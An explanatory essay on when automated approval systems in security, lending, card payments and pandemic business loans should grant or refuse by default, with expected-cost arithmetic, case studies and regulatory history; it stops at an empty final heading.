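# Automated approval systems that fail open or fail closed, and which default suits which harm

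## What it means for an approval system to fail open or fail closed

An automated approval system is software that grants or refuses requests without a person examining each one. Such systems now handle many decisions in credit, health insurance and public benefits. Sometimes the system cannot decide a request in the ordinary way because part of it has broken, the information about the request is inconclusive, or the time for deciding has run out. The outcome then depends on the system's default. If it grants the request or keeps a payment going, it defaults to grant, which engineers call failing open. If it refuses the request or stops the payment, it defaults to refuse, or fails closed. Either default will sometimes be a mistake, and mistaken grants usually hurt different people than mistaken refusals do.

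The terms come from engineering, and the simplest example is an electric door lock. A "fail safe" lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut, while a "fail secure" lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Fail safe locks are usually described as letting people escape from a fire, and fail secure locks as protecting what is inside.

According to iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022), a guide for people who specify door hardware, the terms usually describe only the outside of the door, and most locks of either type let people out at all times. Fail secure locks are therefore much more common where the lock only controls entry, since a fail safe lock on an exterior door would let anyone in whenever the power failed. The exceptions are mostly locks that can hold people in, such as electromagnetic locks, and building codes typically require these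 to release on a fire alarm or a power failure. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin for the US government's medical research campuses, requires fail secure locks on biocontainment areas, provided that the doors still meet the rules on exits.

A door can block entry and still allow exit during the same power cut. It has a separate default for each direction because being trapped and being burgled are different harms with different victims. The term "fail-safe" can describe either default. A fail-safe lock opens when it loses power, while a fail-safe railway signal drops to "danger" when its cable breaks, which stops the train. In computer security, the term has come to mean that the system refuses access.

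### From file permissions to web traffic

That last usage goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles. Under this principle, nobody has access to anything unless a rule explicitly permits it. The passage, which Levchenko (2017) reprinted in *CSE 127* for a university security course, gives two reasons. The first is that any large system contains some objects its designers have not thought about enough, and refusing access to those is safer. The second is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let people in and may never be noticed in ordinary use.

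The point about detection is good for computer files, but it assumes that a refused user will complain to somebody who can fix the fault, and that little is lost before the repair. Those assumptions are more likely to be true for a programmer locked out of a directory than for an applicant who needs approval to pay the rent.

Smith (2012) illustrated the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets insiders leave, and observed that the original wording suits safety and control systems as well as access control. Security specialists have often narrowed the principle to "deny by default", and this version is now usually repeated without citing its source. Of the 148 papers on safe and secure defaults that Ruohonen (2024) reviewed in *SoK*, only two cited the 1975 paper. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "failing open"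 as a defect in its own right and attributes it to a wish to keep products working and support costs low.

Cloudflare, which screens and delivers traffic for other firms' websites, moved the other way after two outages in late 2025. On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled a configuration file with duplicate entries (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The file supplied input features to a model that scores each request by whether it seems to come from a bot. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the duplicates pushed the file over the limit. On Cloudflare's newer proxy, the program that requests pass through, the software crashed, and visitors got error pages for all traffic that depended on the bot module. Core traffic took about three hours to recover.

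The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that didn't use the score saw no effect, but sites with rules to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors, because a zero counted as a bot under those rules. The proxy itself had failed open, but in combination with those rules it failed closed. The default of a whole system depends on what the last component in the chain does with a missing answer.

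The second outage came on 5 December, when engineers switched off an internal testing tool and triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years (Cloudflare, 2025). For about 25 minutes, sites that accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors to nearly every request. In response, the company announced "fail-open" error handling. If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would log the error and then either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. In *Code Orange* (2025), its recovery plan of 19 December, Cloudflare accepted that a failure of the bot module should not have stopped traffic by default.

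By spring 2026, when Cloudflare reported in a second post on *Code Orange* that the work was complete, its policy had become more specific. Systems now use the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". Where no such configuration exists, engineers have decided case by case whether reduced service is better than none, and the bot module fails open. The company also traced both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid, so the system refused by default even though nobody had weighed the harms and chosen refusal.

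MITRE's warning and Cloudflare's reform can be reconciled, because the harm from failing open depends on the system. If a bot filter fails open, some unwanted automated traffic reaches a website for a few hours. If a login check fails open, strangers may reach a company's internal records. Cloudflare's login service also broke in November, and none of the users whose authentication failed reached the application behind it, which is presumably what the application owners would want.

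### Three triggers

A lock that loses power and a proxy that crashes are both examples of a *broken component*. An approval system can also fall back on its default because of *weak evidence* or a *missed deadline*, and people often use "failing open" without distinguishing the three.

A component failure does not show whether a pending request is valid. Requests that arrive during an accidental outage are probably the usual mix, so roughly the usual share of them is valid. This is no longer true if someone caused the failure on purpose, and a system that fails open gives attackers a reason to do so. MITRE gives the example of network switches that broadcast traffic to every connected machine when an address table overflows. A spoofing attack may cause this overflow, which lets an eavesdropper pick up the traffic.

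When evidence is weak, the system can be working properly and the answer still be unclear, for example because a document is illegible or two records disagree about an address. Another document might help, but repairing the software will not. An outage affects whoever applies that day, whereas a rule of refusing doubtful requests repeatedly affects the same people, those with incomplete or inconsistent records.

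An authority can miss a deadline even when the application is complete and easy to decide, because nobody has opened it. Legislators have long had to decide what an authority's silence means. ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, from a positive one, in which a claim counts as granted unless the authority refuses it in time. Most legal systems use both. Article 13(4) of the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), on services in the single market, follows the positive model. An authorisation counts as granted if the authority does not respond within the set period, a rule known as deemed approval. The authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, if the complexity of the matter justifies it and the authority tells the applicant before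 the original period ends. Member states may also make other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties.

Deadlines also differ from the other triggers because the decider controls whether they are met. Under deemed approval, an authority that misses the deadline loses the chance to refuse. Where silence means refusal, an authority can turn people down without giving a reason by letting the deadline pass. A system may sensibly grant on one trigger and refuse on another, so a statement that it "fails closed" is incomplete unless it specifies the trigger.

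### What "pending" means

An applicant is in an interim state while a decision, review or appeal is under way. US work permits show why this state is rarely neutral between yes and no, even though the word "pending" suggests it is.

Until late October 2025, foreign nationals in certain categories who applied on time to renew a work permit got an automatic extension of up to 540 days, according to Boston University's *DHS Ends 540-Day Automatic EAD Extension* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security's *Removal of the Automatic Extension of Employment Authorization Documents* (2025), an interim rule published on 30 October, ended the extension for renewals filed from that day on. LeadingAge, which represents organisations that care for older people, noted in *DHS Seeks to End Automatic Employment Authorization Documents Extensions* that many renewals still took more than twelve months.

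Suppose two workers have identical files and wait equally long for a decision, but one applied the day before the change and the other the day after. If their old permits expire while both applications are pending, one worker can keep the job and the other cannot, and a later approval does not restore the lost wages. Until the agency decides, one application has the effect of a grant and the other of a refusal. An agency can soften the choice, for instance by paying part of a benefit while it checks the rest, but it still has to grant or withhold each part in the meantime.

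### Two mistakes and the price of each

A *wrongful grant* is the approval of a request that the system should have refused. A *wrongful denial* is the refusal of a valid request, or the stopping of a payment to someone entitled to it. The more familiar phrase "false positive" can mean either error, depending on what the system is checking for. In bot or fraud detection it means a wrongful denial, and Prince used it this way for legitimate visitors whom bot rules had blocked. In an eligibility check, a positive finding is "eligible", so a false positive is a wrongful grant to an ineligible applicant.

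A little arithmetic shows how the two mistakes trade off. Let p be the probability that a request is valid, given everything the system has to go on. Let C_G be the cost of a wrongful grant and C_D the cost of a wrongful denial, both measured against a correct decision, which counts as zero. Granting goes wrong only if the request is invalid, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_G. Refusing goes wrong only if the request is valid, so its expected cost is p × C_D. Granting is the cheaper course when

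(1 − p) × C_G < p × C_D, which rearranges to p > C_G / (C_G + C_D).

The right-hand side is the *grant threshold*, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half. If a wrongful grant costs 100 and a wrongful denial costs 400, the threshold is 100/500, or 0.2, so the system should grant some requests that are probably invalid. At p = 0.3, for example, granting has an expected cost of 70 and refusing has an expected cost of 120. During an outage, when the system has no estimate for the individual request, the designer can use the usual share of valid requests as p.

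Many systems have another option, which is to send the request to a reviewer. Suppose that a review costs r and always finds the right answer. It beats refusing when r < p × C_D and beats granting when r < (1 − p) × C_G. Review is therefore the best choice when

r / C_D < p < 1 − r / C_G.

With r = 20 and the same costs as before, that range runs from 0.05 to 0.8.

| Probability that the request is valid | Expected cost of granting | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest course |
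|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97 | 12 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0.10 | 90 | 40 | 20 | Review |
| 0.30 | 70 | 120 | 20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 200 | 20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 10 | 360 | 20 | Grant |

The range shrinks as r rises, and at r = 80 it narrows to a single point, the grant threshold of 0.2. If the price r is above 80, no request is worth reviewing.

The expected loss from a review includes any harm done while the applicant waits. Suppose that applicants get nothing while they wait, and that a valid applicant loses 100 by waiting. If p is the probability that a request is valid, the expected loss from a review is then 20 + 100p, and the range of p in which review is best shrinks to between roughly 0.07 and 0.4. A request with an even chance of being valid, which was best reviewed when waiting did no harm, is now better granted outright. If a wrongful grant is easy to undo, the system can instead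 grant the request provisionally and review it afterwards.

The assumption that reviews are accurate also matters a good deal, especially when the reviewer is a second copy of the AI model that made the first decision. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap. The 90% figure may not apply to approval decisions, because the model was small and a handoff is not quite a review. Still, a reviewer that repeats the original mistake adds r to the total without reducing the error.

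The formulas don't specify whose costs to count. Suppose the decider bears all of the 100 lost on a wrongful grant but only 10 of the 400 lost on a wrongful denial, and the applicant bears the other 390. A decider that counts only its own losses has a threshold of 100/110, or about 0.91. It refuses every request between 0.2 and 0.91, even though granting them would cost less in total. It also won't pay for reviews, since a review costs 20 and a wrongful denial costs the decider only 10.

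A decider can also be biased toward granting. If it bears only 5 of the 100 lost on a wrongful grant, because somebody else supplied the money, and 95 of the 400 lost on a wrongful denial, because it forgoes fees and customers, its threshold is 5/(5 + 95), or 0.05. It will then grant requests with p between 0.05 and 0.2, which would be cheaper overall to refuse. More accurate estimates of p would not correct either decider's bias, because neither has made a prediction error. The threshold will move only if somebody changes what each mistake costs the decider, for instance by fining it for wrongful denials or making it repay wrongful grants.

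## Consumer loans, where lenders refuse when unsure

A lender loses its own money when it approves a bad loan, but most of the harm from refusing a good one falls on the applicant. Lenders therefore tend to refuse by default when the evidence is weak. This caution sometimes protects borrowers too, but it makes mistaken refusals hard to find, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

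### From a score to a decision

An automated lender usually starts from a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. In a traditional system, each item in the application earns points, which the lender has set by analysing many earlier customers' repayment histories. The software adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. A sample refusal letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, lists four reasons the applicant fell short: bank references, type of occupation, credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report.

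The pass mark doesn't decide every application. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on refusal notices, describes systems that automatically refuse anyone with a particular negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, and systems that refer applicants whose scores fall into a "gray band" to a member of staff. Staff can check whether a payslip is genuine, but they can't find out whether the applicant will repay, so a review resolves less uncertainty here than when the question is about an existing fact.

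If the lender can't decide because the applicant has left something out, it may refuse the application as incomplete, or it may ask for the information and set a deadline, after which it can insist on a new application. But if the rest of the file is enough to decide on, the lender can't give incompleteness as its reason for refusing.

An applicant with a thin file may have supplied everything the lender asked for but have little history of borrowing. The sample letter describes both the bank references and the credit experience as "insufficient", meaning the evidence was missing rather than bad. The CFPB's standard checklist also lists having too few credit references as a reason for refusal. A lender that gives few points for an absent record treats it much like a poor one.

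Once the application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. Silence doesn't count as approval, and the applicant receives no money until the lender pays out the loan. Any delay, including one caused by a software failure, therefore acts as a refusal while it lasts.

### The lender's threshold

In lending, a valid request is one from somebody who would repay. Suppose a lender earns 100 on a loan of 1,000 if the borrower repays and loses 600, after recoveries, if the borrower defaults. A wrongful grant then costs the lender 600 and a wrongful denial costs it 100, so it should grant the loan only if the probability of repayment is above 600/700, or about 86%.

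A threshold this high is enough to explain why lenders refuse applicants with thin files, even without misjudging them as a group or being prejudiced against them. Suppose that 80% of these applicants would repay, but the lender can't tell which ones. Lending to 100 of them would earn 8,000 from those who repaid and lose 12,000 on the rest. To avoid the net loss of 4,000, the lender refuses all 100, and 80 of those refusals are wrongful denials.

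So far the calculation includes only the lender's money. If a creditworthy applicant loses 200 by being turned away, perhaps because they can't repair their car and lose their job, the cost of a wrongful denial rises to 300. If a borrower who defaults suffers 150 in harm from collection fees and a damaged credit record, the cost of a wrongful grant rises to 750.

| Costs that count | Wrongful grant | Wrongful denial | Lend if repayment is more likely than |
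|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's only | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Plus a creditworthy applicant's loss from refusal | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| Plus a defaulting borrower's harm | 750 | 300 | 71% |

A profit-seeking lender refuses applicants with a 71% to 86% chance of repaying, even though lending to them would be better overall. At 80%, the average loan loses the lender 40 and benefits the applicant by 130. The lender could cover its loss by charging more. If a repaid loan earned 150 instead of 100, the lender would break even at 80%, and borrowers who repaid would still be 150 better off than if it had refused them. However, the higher price might push some borrowers into default, and the law may cap what a lender can charge.

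Lenders have good reason to be cautious. They can't easily grant a loan provisionally and check later, since the borrower may already have spent the money. A refused applicant can try another lender, although this helps little if every lender relies on similar scores. A firm that routinely lost 40 per loan would also need someone else, such as its safer borrowers or the taxpayer, to cover the losses.

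The lender's losses are also much easier to measure than the applicant's, because the 600 appears in its accounts while the 200 and the 150 are guesses. If a creditworthy applicant lost only 50 from a refusal, the overall threshold would be 83%, slightly below the lender's own.

### When approval hurts the borrower

A more generous lender isn't always kinder to its applicants, because default harms the borrower. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modelled how a loan changes the borrower's later credit score, at a time when most research on fair algorithms looked only at the moment of decision. The model was applied to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. In the model, repaying raised a score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so a loan raised the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment was above two thirds.

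The lender's threshold was stricter. The lender needed an 80% chance of repayment if a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, and about 91% if it cost ten times the profit. In this model, a profit-maximising lender would therefore not lower a group's average score, but it would refuse some people a loan would probably have helped.

Liu and colleagues then required the lender to approve Black and white applicants at equal rates. With the four-to-one ratio, the lender approved so many Black applicants with a poor chance of repaying that the group's average score fell. With the ten-to-one ratio, the lender was already so cautious that the same rule did not lower the average. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower it under either ratio.

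These results depend on the assumed score changes and on the assumption that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. In the model, a person who loses a job because they were refused a car loan suffers no direct harm. The model does show that a rule meant to reduce wrongful denials can hurt the group it is supposed to help if it forces lenders to approve applicants with low enough scores.

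*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxed some of these assumptions by introducing an algorithm that doesn't need a known formula for how loans affect people. It learns from records of what happened after earlier decisions, such as applicants' savings rates two years later. But someone must have collected those records, and a lender has little reason to track the finances of people it turned away.

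In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked whether lending slightly below the break-even point could eventually pay for itself. They used US credit data to simulate 500,000 applicants, with a default costing five times the profit on a repaid loan. In their model, a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points and a default lowered it by 150. Applicants then reapplied under the same rules.

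A lender considering only first-round profit would set a pass mark of about 655 for Black applicants, who had lower scores on average. The pass mark that minimised the lender's losses on the second round was lower, because borrowers who had repaid were better risks when they returned. It was about 620 if repayment added 37.5 points to a borrower's score, 580 if it added 75, and 550 if it added 150.

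This gain appeared when fairness meant reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group. When it meant equalizing the two groups' refusal rates, the lender also turned away more white applicants, and in the version with a 75-point gain its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The model also assumes that borrowers return to the same lender. In a competitive market, a borrower whose score has improved may go to a rival, and the lender that took the original risk would get nothing for it.

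Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's measured accuracy can improve because its customers have become worse off, which is a reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of success. In an extreme version of the model, scores never rose, and they fell only after a default. Approving more weak applicants led to more defaults. The lender then correctly refused those people in the second round, which raised its measured accuracy.

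### What a refusal hides

Lenders observe repayment only among the people they lend to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome a model learns from. Wrongful refusals are therefore much more likely to go uncorrected than wrongful approvals.

Suppose 90% of 200 applicants with short credit histories would repay, but the lender's model estimates that only 80% would. That is below the 86% threshold, so the lender refuses them all. The refused applicants produce no repayment records, so when the lender retrains its model a year later, the new data contain no evidence that the estimate was too low. The lender refuses the next 200 similar applicants as well, and never finds out that it gave up an expected profit of 6,000 each time.

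If the model instead overestimates repayment, the lender soon finds out. Suppose that 80% of the group would repay but the model estimates 90%. The lender approves all 200, about 40 default, and it loses around 8,000. Those defaults enter the data and lower the next version's estimate, so an overestimate tends to be corrected, while an underestimate can last indefinitely.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about detection therefore fails for loans. A refused borrower may well complain, but can't prove that they would have repaid.

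The same gap distorts how lenders assess their models. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common approach in which a model is trained and evaluated on the accepted cases as though they were the whole population. This makes a lender with very few defaults look excellent, even if it has refused many good applicants.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

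The cheapest remedy is *reject inference*, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. One method, augmentation, gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones. If a lender approved one in four applicants of a certain type, each approved borrower counts four times. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that this assumes the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the application. The assumption fails if staff picked that one in four for good reasons they never recorded. And if the lender refused everybody of that type, it has no such borrowers to reweight and can only extrapolate from safer ones.

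Other methods model the approval decision and the default together, or train a model on the outcomes it predicts for refused applicants. It is hard to know whether any of these methods work. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), a real test requires an unbiased sample that includes refused applicants and their actual outcomes. A lender with such a sample would have much less need for reject inference. The paper proposes a substitute measure that doesn't require those outcomes, but it can't supply the missing data.

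A lender can obtain those facts by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 500 of them and 70% repay. Using the earlier figures, the experiment costs the lender 55,000 and measures the group's repayment rate to within about four percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 people, the margin would be about 13 points, which is too wide to settle many close decisions.

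The experiment also harms the 150 borrowers who default, and they didn't volunteer for it. Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning by exploration raises ethical concerns in some settings, such as deciding bail by a coin flip. A random loan is easier to defend than a random refusal of bail, since the applicant asked for the money and most of these borrowers benefit. The lender can reduce the harm by offering smaller loans or by choosing only people just below the cutoff. If 80% of 500 such borrowers repaid, the cost to the lender would fall to 20,000, but it would learn little about applicants further down.

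A third source of evidence is the applicant's other loans. If one lender refused somebody who then repaid a loan from another, a credit bureau may have a record of the repayment. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* warns that buying such data can be unrealistic for some institutions. The other loan may also have had a different size or price, which affects the chance of default. The method works worst for people whom every lender refuses, because they have no other loans to examine. Applicants with little credit history are especially likely to be in this group.

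### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

In the US, a lender that refuses a consumer must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just cite internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score. These requirements come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and its implementing rules, Regulation B.

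The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must match the factors it considered or scored, even if it is unclear how those factors relate to repayment. One example in the official commentary is "age of automobile". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

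CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. A lender could not use a model too opaque for it to give accurate reasons, and not understanding its own system was no defence. The same duty would cover a lender that used a language model as its underwriter. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick the nearest item on the standard checklist if it wasn't the real reason. For example, if a model lowered an applicant's score because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

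The 2022 circular also explained that the notices are meant to discourage discrimination, show people how to improve their credit, and let applicants correct mistakes if the lender relied on wrong information. A notice can therefore expose a wrongful denial caused by, say, somebody else's debt on the applicant's file. It does much less for a person with an accurate but thin file, because "insufficient credit experience" may be true of an applicant who would have repaid.

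CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not criticise the reasoning of either circular. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law centre, pointed out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary had not changed. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, but the bureau has become less likely to pursue lenders that give poor ones.

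A larger change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. On 21 July 2026, the regulation stopped recognising "disparate impact", the principle that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for groups that lenders have historically underserved. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

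A policy of refusing applicants with thin credit files is neutral on its face, so disparate impact was one of the few grounds on which they could challenge it. The special programmes let lenders approve people whom their ordinary criteria would exclude, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule practically eliminates those run for profit. Both changes reduce the legal pressure on lenders to consider wrongful denials. It remains unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

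## Credit granted by default, in card payments and pandemic business loans

Consumer lenders refuse applicants they are unsure about, but some systems approve requests they cannot check. When a cardholder's bank is offline, the card network may approve purchases on its behalf. During the pandemic, the US government backed business loans made largely on the basis of borrowers' own statements. Card networks limit the loss from an unchecked approval, while the loan programme could lose up to $10 million on a single borrower.

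### When the cardholder's bank does not answer

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends the details to the shop's bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the card is genuine and active, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. Its answer returns by the same route, usually within seconds. An approval only reserves the money, and the banks transfer it later.

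If the issuer doesn't reply in time, the request goes to *stand-in processing*, in which the network decides on the issuer's behalf, or to another backup that the issuer has chosen. The missed deadline triggers the fallback whether the issuer's system has crashed or is merely slow. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* require every bank that issues Mastercards to use stand-in processing. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* says Visa's version is as old as its network and covers routine maintenance as well as outages.

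During stand-in processing, the network may not have the customer's current balance, but Mastercard requires it to verify the code that a card's chip generates for each purchase, which a copied card can't easily reproduce. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the customer can pay.

The issuer sets limits on what the network may approve, but Mastercard generally doesn't let issuers set them below a default minimum. Standard debit cards in the United States are an exception. The lowest limit an issuer can set for these is four transactions and $50 in total on the first day of an outage, rising to six transactions and $200 by the fourth day. The minimum presumably exists because a refusal also harms the shop and the network, and an issuer that ignored that harm might approve nothing.

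The formula for expected costs shows why a limit makes sense. Suppose that 99% of requests are valid, that refusing a valid one costs $2 in lost fees and annoyance whatever the price, and that an invalid payment loses the full price. For a purchase of A dollars, approving has an expected cost of 0.01 × A and refusing has an expected cost of 0.99 × 2, or $1.98. Approving is cheaper for any purchase under $198. If thieves hear about the outage and the valid share falls to 95%, the break-even price drops to $38. In general,

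highest amount to approve = p × C_D / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the request is valid and C_D is the cost of a wrongful denial. A limit on each purchase isn't enough on its own, because a thief could make many small ones. That is a good reason for the limits on the daily number and total.

### Offline approvals and liability

Some card chips can approve a small purchase offline if the issuer allows it and the amount is within the terminal's limit. If the chip can't do this, the terminal must try to go online, and must decline the purchase if that fails. A customer may therefore be approved when the issuer is down but refused when the shop has lost its connection.

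Mastercard also defaults to refusal in some cases where a terminal can't read a card's chip and falls back on the magnetic stripe, which is much easier to copy. Issuers in Canada, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Middle East and Africa must decline such a purchase if the shop is in any of those regions. In other cases, issuers may decline it. Anyone can easily damage a chip on purpose, so approving these payments would give criminals a way around the chip's security.

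An issuer is liable for everything that Mastercard approves on its behalf. If the real cardholder overspent, the issuer can try to collect the money, but if a thief used the card, the issuer may have to bear the loss. Under rules published by Visa (2024), the acquirer generally bears the loss from a counterfeit card if the purchase needed an authorisation and nobody obtained one, although separate rules take precedence for some chip transactions. Under both arrangements, the loss tends to fall on the side where the check failed, which gives that side a reason to keep its systems working.

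Mastercard also limits how often card issuers may refuse requests. Its general rule for credit cards requires issuers to approve at least 70% of cash machine requests and caps the share they may decline for each of several reasons, such as 10% for insufficient funds. An unusually strict issuer must therefore explain itself or change its settings, although the quota doesn't show which of its refusals were wrong.

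### Imitating the bank's decision

Older stand-in systems applied fixed rules to all of an issuer's cards. Visa (2020) announced a version that uses deep learning to analyse each cardholder's past purchases. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorisation* describes a similar service that considers more than 200 variables. Issuers can also give Mastercard a spending limit for each card in advance, which partly makes up for the missing balance.

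In Visa's tests, its model matched the issuer's probable decision 95% of the time, according to Digital Transactions, a payments magazine. Finextra's *Visa uses AI to reduce declined transactions during service outages* reports Visa's claim that the model could reduce declines by up to 50% in some cases. Mastercard advertises a 20% increase in approval rates in *Payment resiliency*.

These figures suggest that the older rules turned away many customers whose banks would have approved them. But they come from companies selling the service, and they don't include how many bad payments the new models let through. Any system can approve more requests by letting through more fraud. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often issuers approve. If an issuer approves 95 of every 100 requests, a rule that approved everything would also match the issuer's decisions 95% of the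 time.

A model that imitates an issuer's decisions will also repeat its mistakes, including its habit of declining some legitimate purchases as suspicious. But some wrongful denials are much easier to find in card payments than in consumer lending, because once the issuer's systems recover, it can check whether a refused customer had enough money at the time.

### Business loans on the borrower's word

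Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) in March 2020 to help small firms keep paying their staff. Firms applied to private lenders, and the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, guaranteed the loans. A typical loan was two and a half times the firm's average monthly payroll, and the government would forgive it if the firm spent the money mainly on wages. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) counts about 11.5 million loans worth $792 billion, an average of about $69,000.

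Applicants certified their own eligibility. Lenders could rely on those statements, and "hold harmless" provisions protected them if the statements proved false. The evidence requirements were deliberately weak because thorough checks would have taken time that many firms didn't have.

Lenders earned about $46 billion in fees, or roughly $4,000 per loan. A lender lost no money on a wrongful grant but gave up about $4,000 by refusing a valid request, so its grant threshold was zero. Its incentive to approve was even stronger because it also gained from an invalid loan if it kept the fee. Careful checks would have added costs and reduced income, though a lender might still have checked to protect its reputation or to avoid prosecution for knowingly helping fraudsters.

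The government also skipped checks it could have made quickly. In 2020, more than 57,000 loans worth $3.6 billion went to recipients listed in Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that agencies use to screen payments. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than $525 billion of PPP money had gone out before the SBA's full fraud-review process was in place. That was about two thirds of the eventual total.

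From January 2021, the Small Business Administration screened Paycheck Protection Program applications before lenders paid out. It stopped 174,000 applications, worth $3.7 billion, that lenders had already approved. Some of those applicants may have been eligible, since the agency's figure covers all "potentially ineligible or fraudulent" applications.

### Three estimates of the fraud

The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 25-10*, a March 2025 update to Congress, repeats the office's estimate that the SBA's pandemic loan programmes paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans. The office based the estimate on investigations, earlier audits and data analysis. The House Committee on Small Business' *COVID 19 Pandemic Loan Fraud Staff Report* attributes $64 billion of the total to the PPP and $136 billion to COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans (EIDL), which the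 SBA made directly.

In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, the finance researchers Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) reached the same total for the PPP using a different method. They searched for signs of misreporting, such as unregistered businesses and several businesses at one home address. They also looked for firms whose loans, which were based on payroll, implied implausibly high pay per employee, and for firms that had reported very different staff numbers to another government programme. About 12% of loans, totalling $64 billion, had at least one of these signs, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*.

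The SBA's own estimate is far lower.

| Source | Loans counted | Amount in the PPP | Share of PPP money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA Office of Inspector General | Potentially fraudulent | $64 billion | 8% |
| Griffin and colleagues | At least one sign of misreporting | $64 billion | 8% |
| SBA | Likely fraudulent after review | $7.4 billion | 0.9% |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The SBA compares a sign of potential fraud to an airport metal detector alarm, which often has a harmless cause. For example, two real businesses can share a house. The agency's software flagged 3.7 million PPP loans. After further screening by a machine-learning model and human reviewers, the agency had referred 188,000 of them to the inspector general by mid-2023 and expected the total to reach 223,000.

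The higher estimates therefore probably include some honest borrowers. But the SBA's reviewers may also have cleared some dishonest ones, especially those with convincing forged documents, and the agency had an interest in showing that it had the problem under control. For the EIDL programme, the SBA could check its estimate by seeing how many borrowers had started to repay. That check would be of little use for the PPP, because honest borrowers expected the government to forgive their loans.

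A comparison with the SBA's later fund for restaurants also suggests that its estimate of PPP fraud is too low. The restaurant fund checked tax records before paying, and about 0.75% of its money went to awards that the SBA considered likely fraudulent. By the same standard, the PPP's rate was only slightly higher, at 0.9%, even though most of its money went out without those checks. Screening by PPP lenders may partly explain the small gap, but it would be surprising if checking in advance made so little difference.

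### Which lenders approved the suspicious loans

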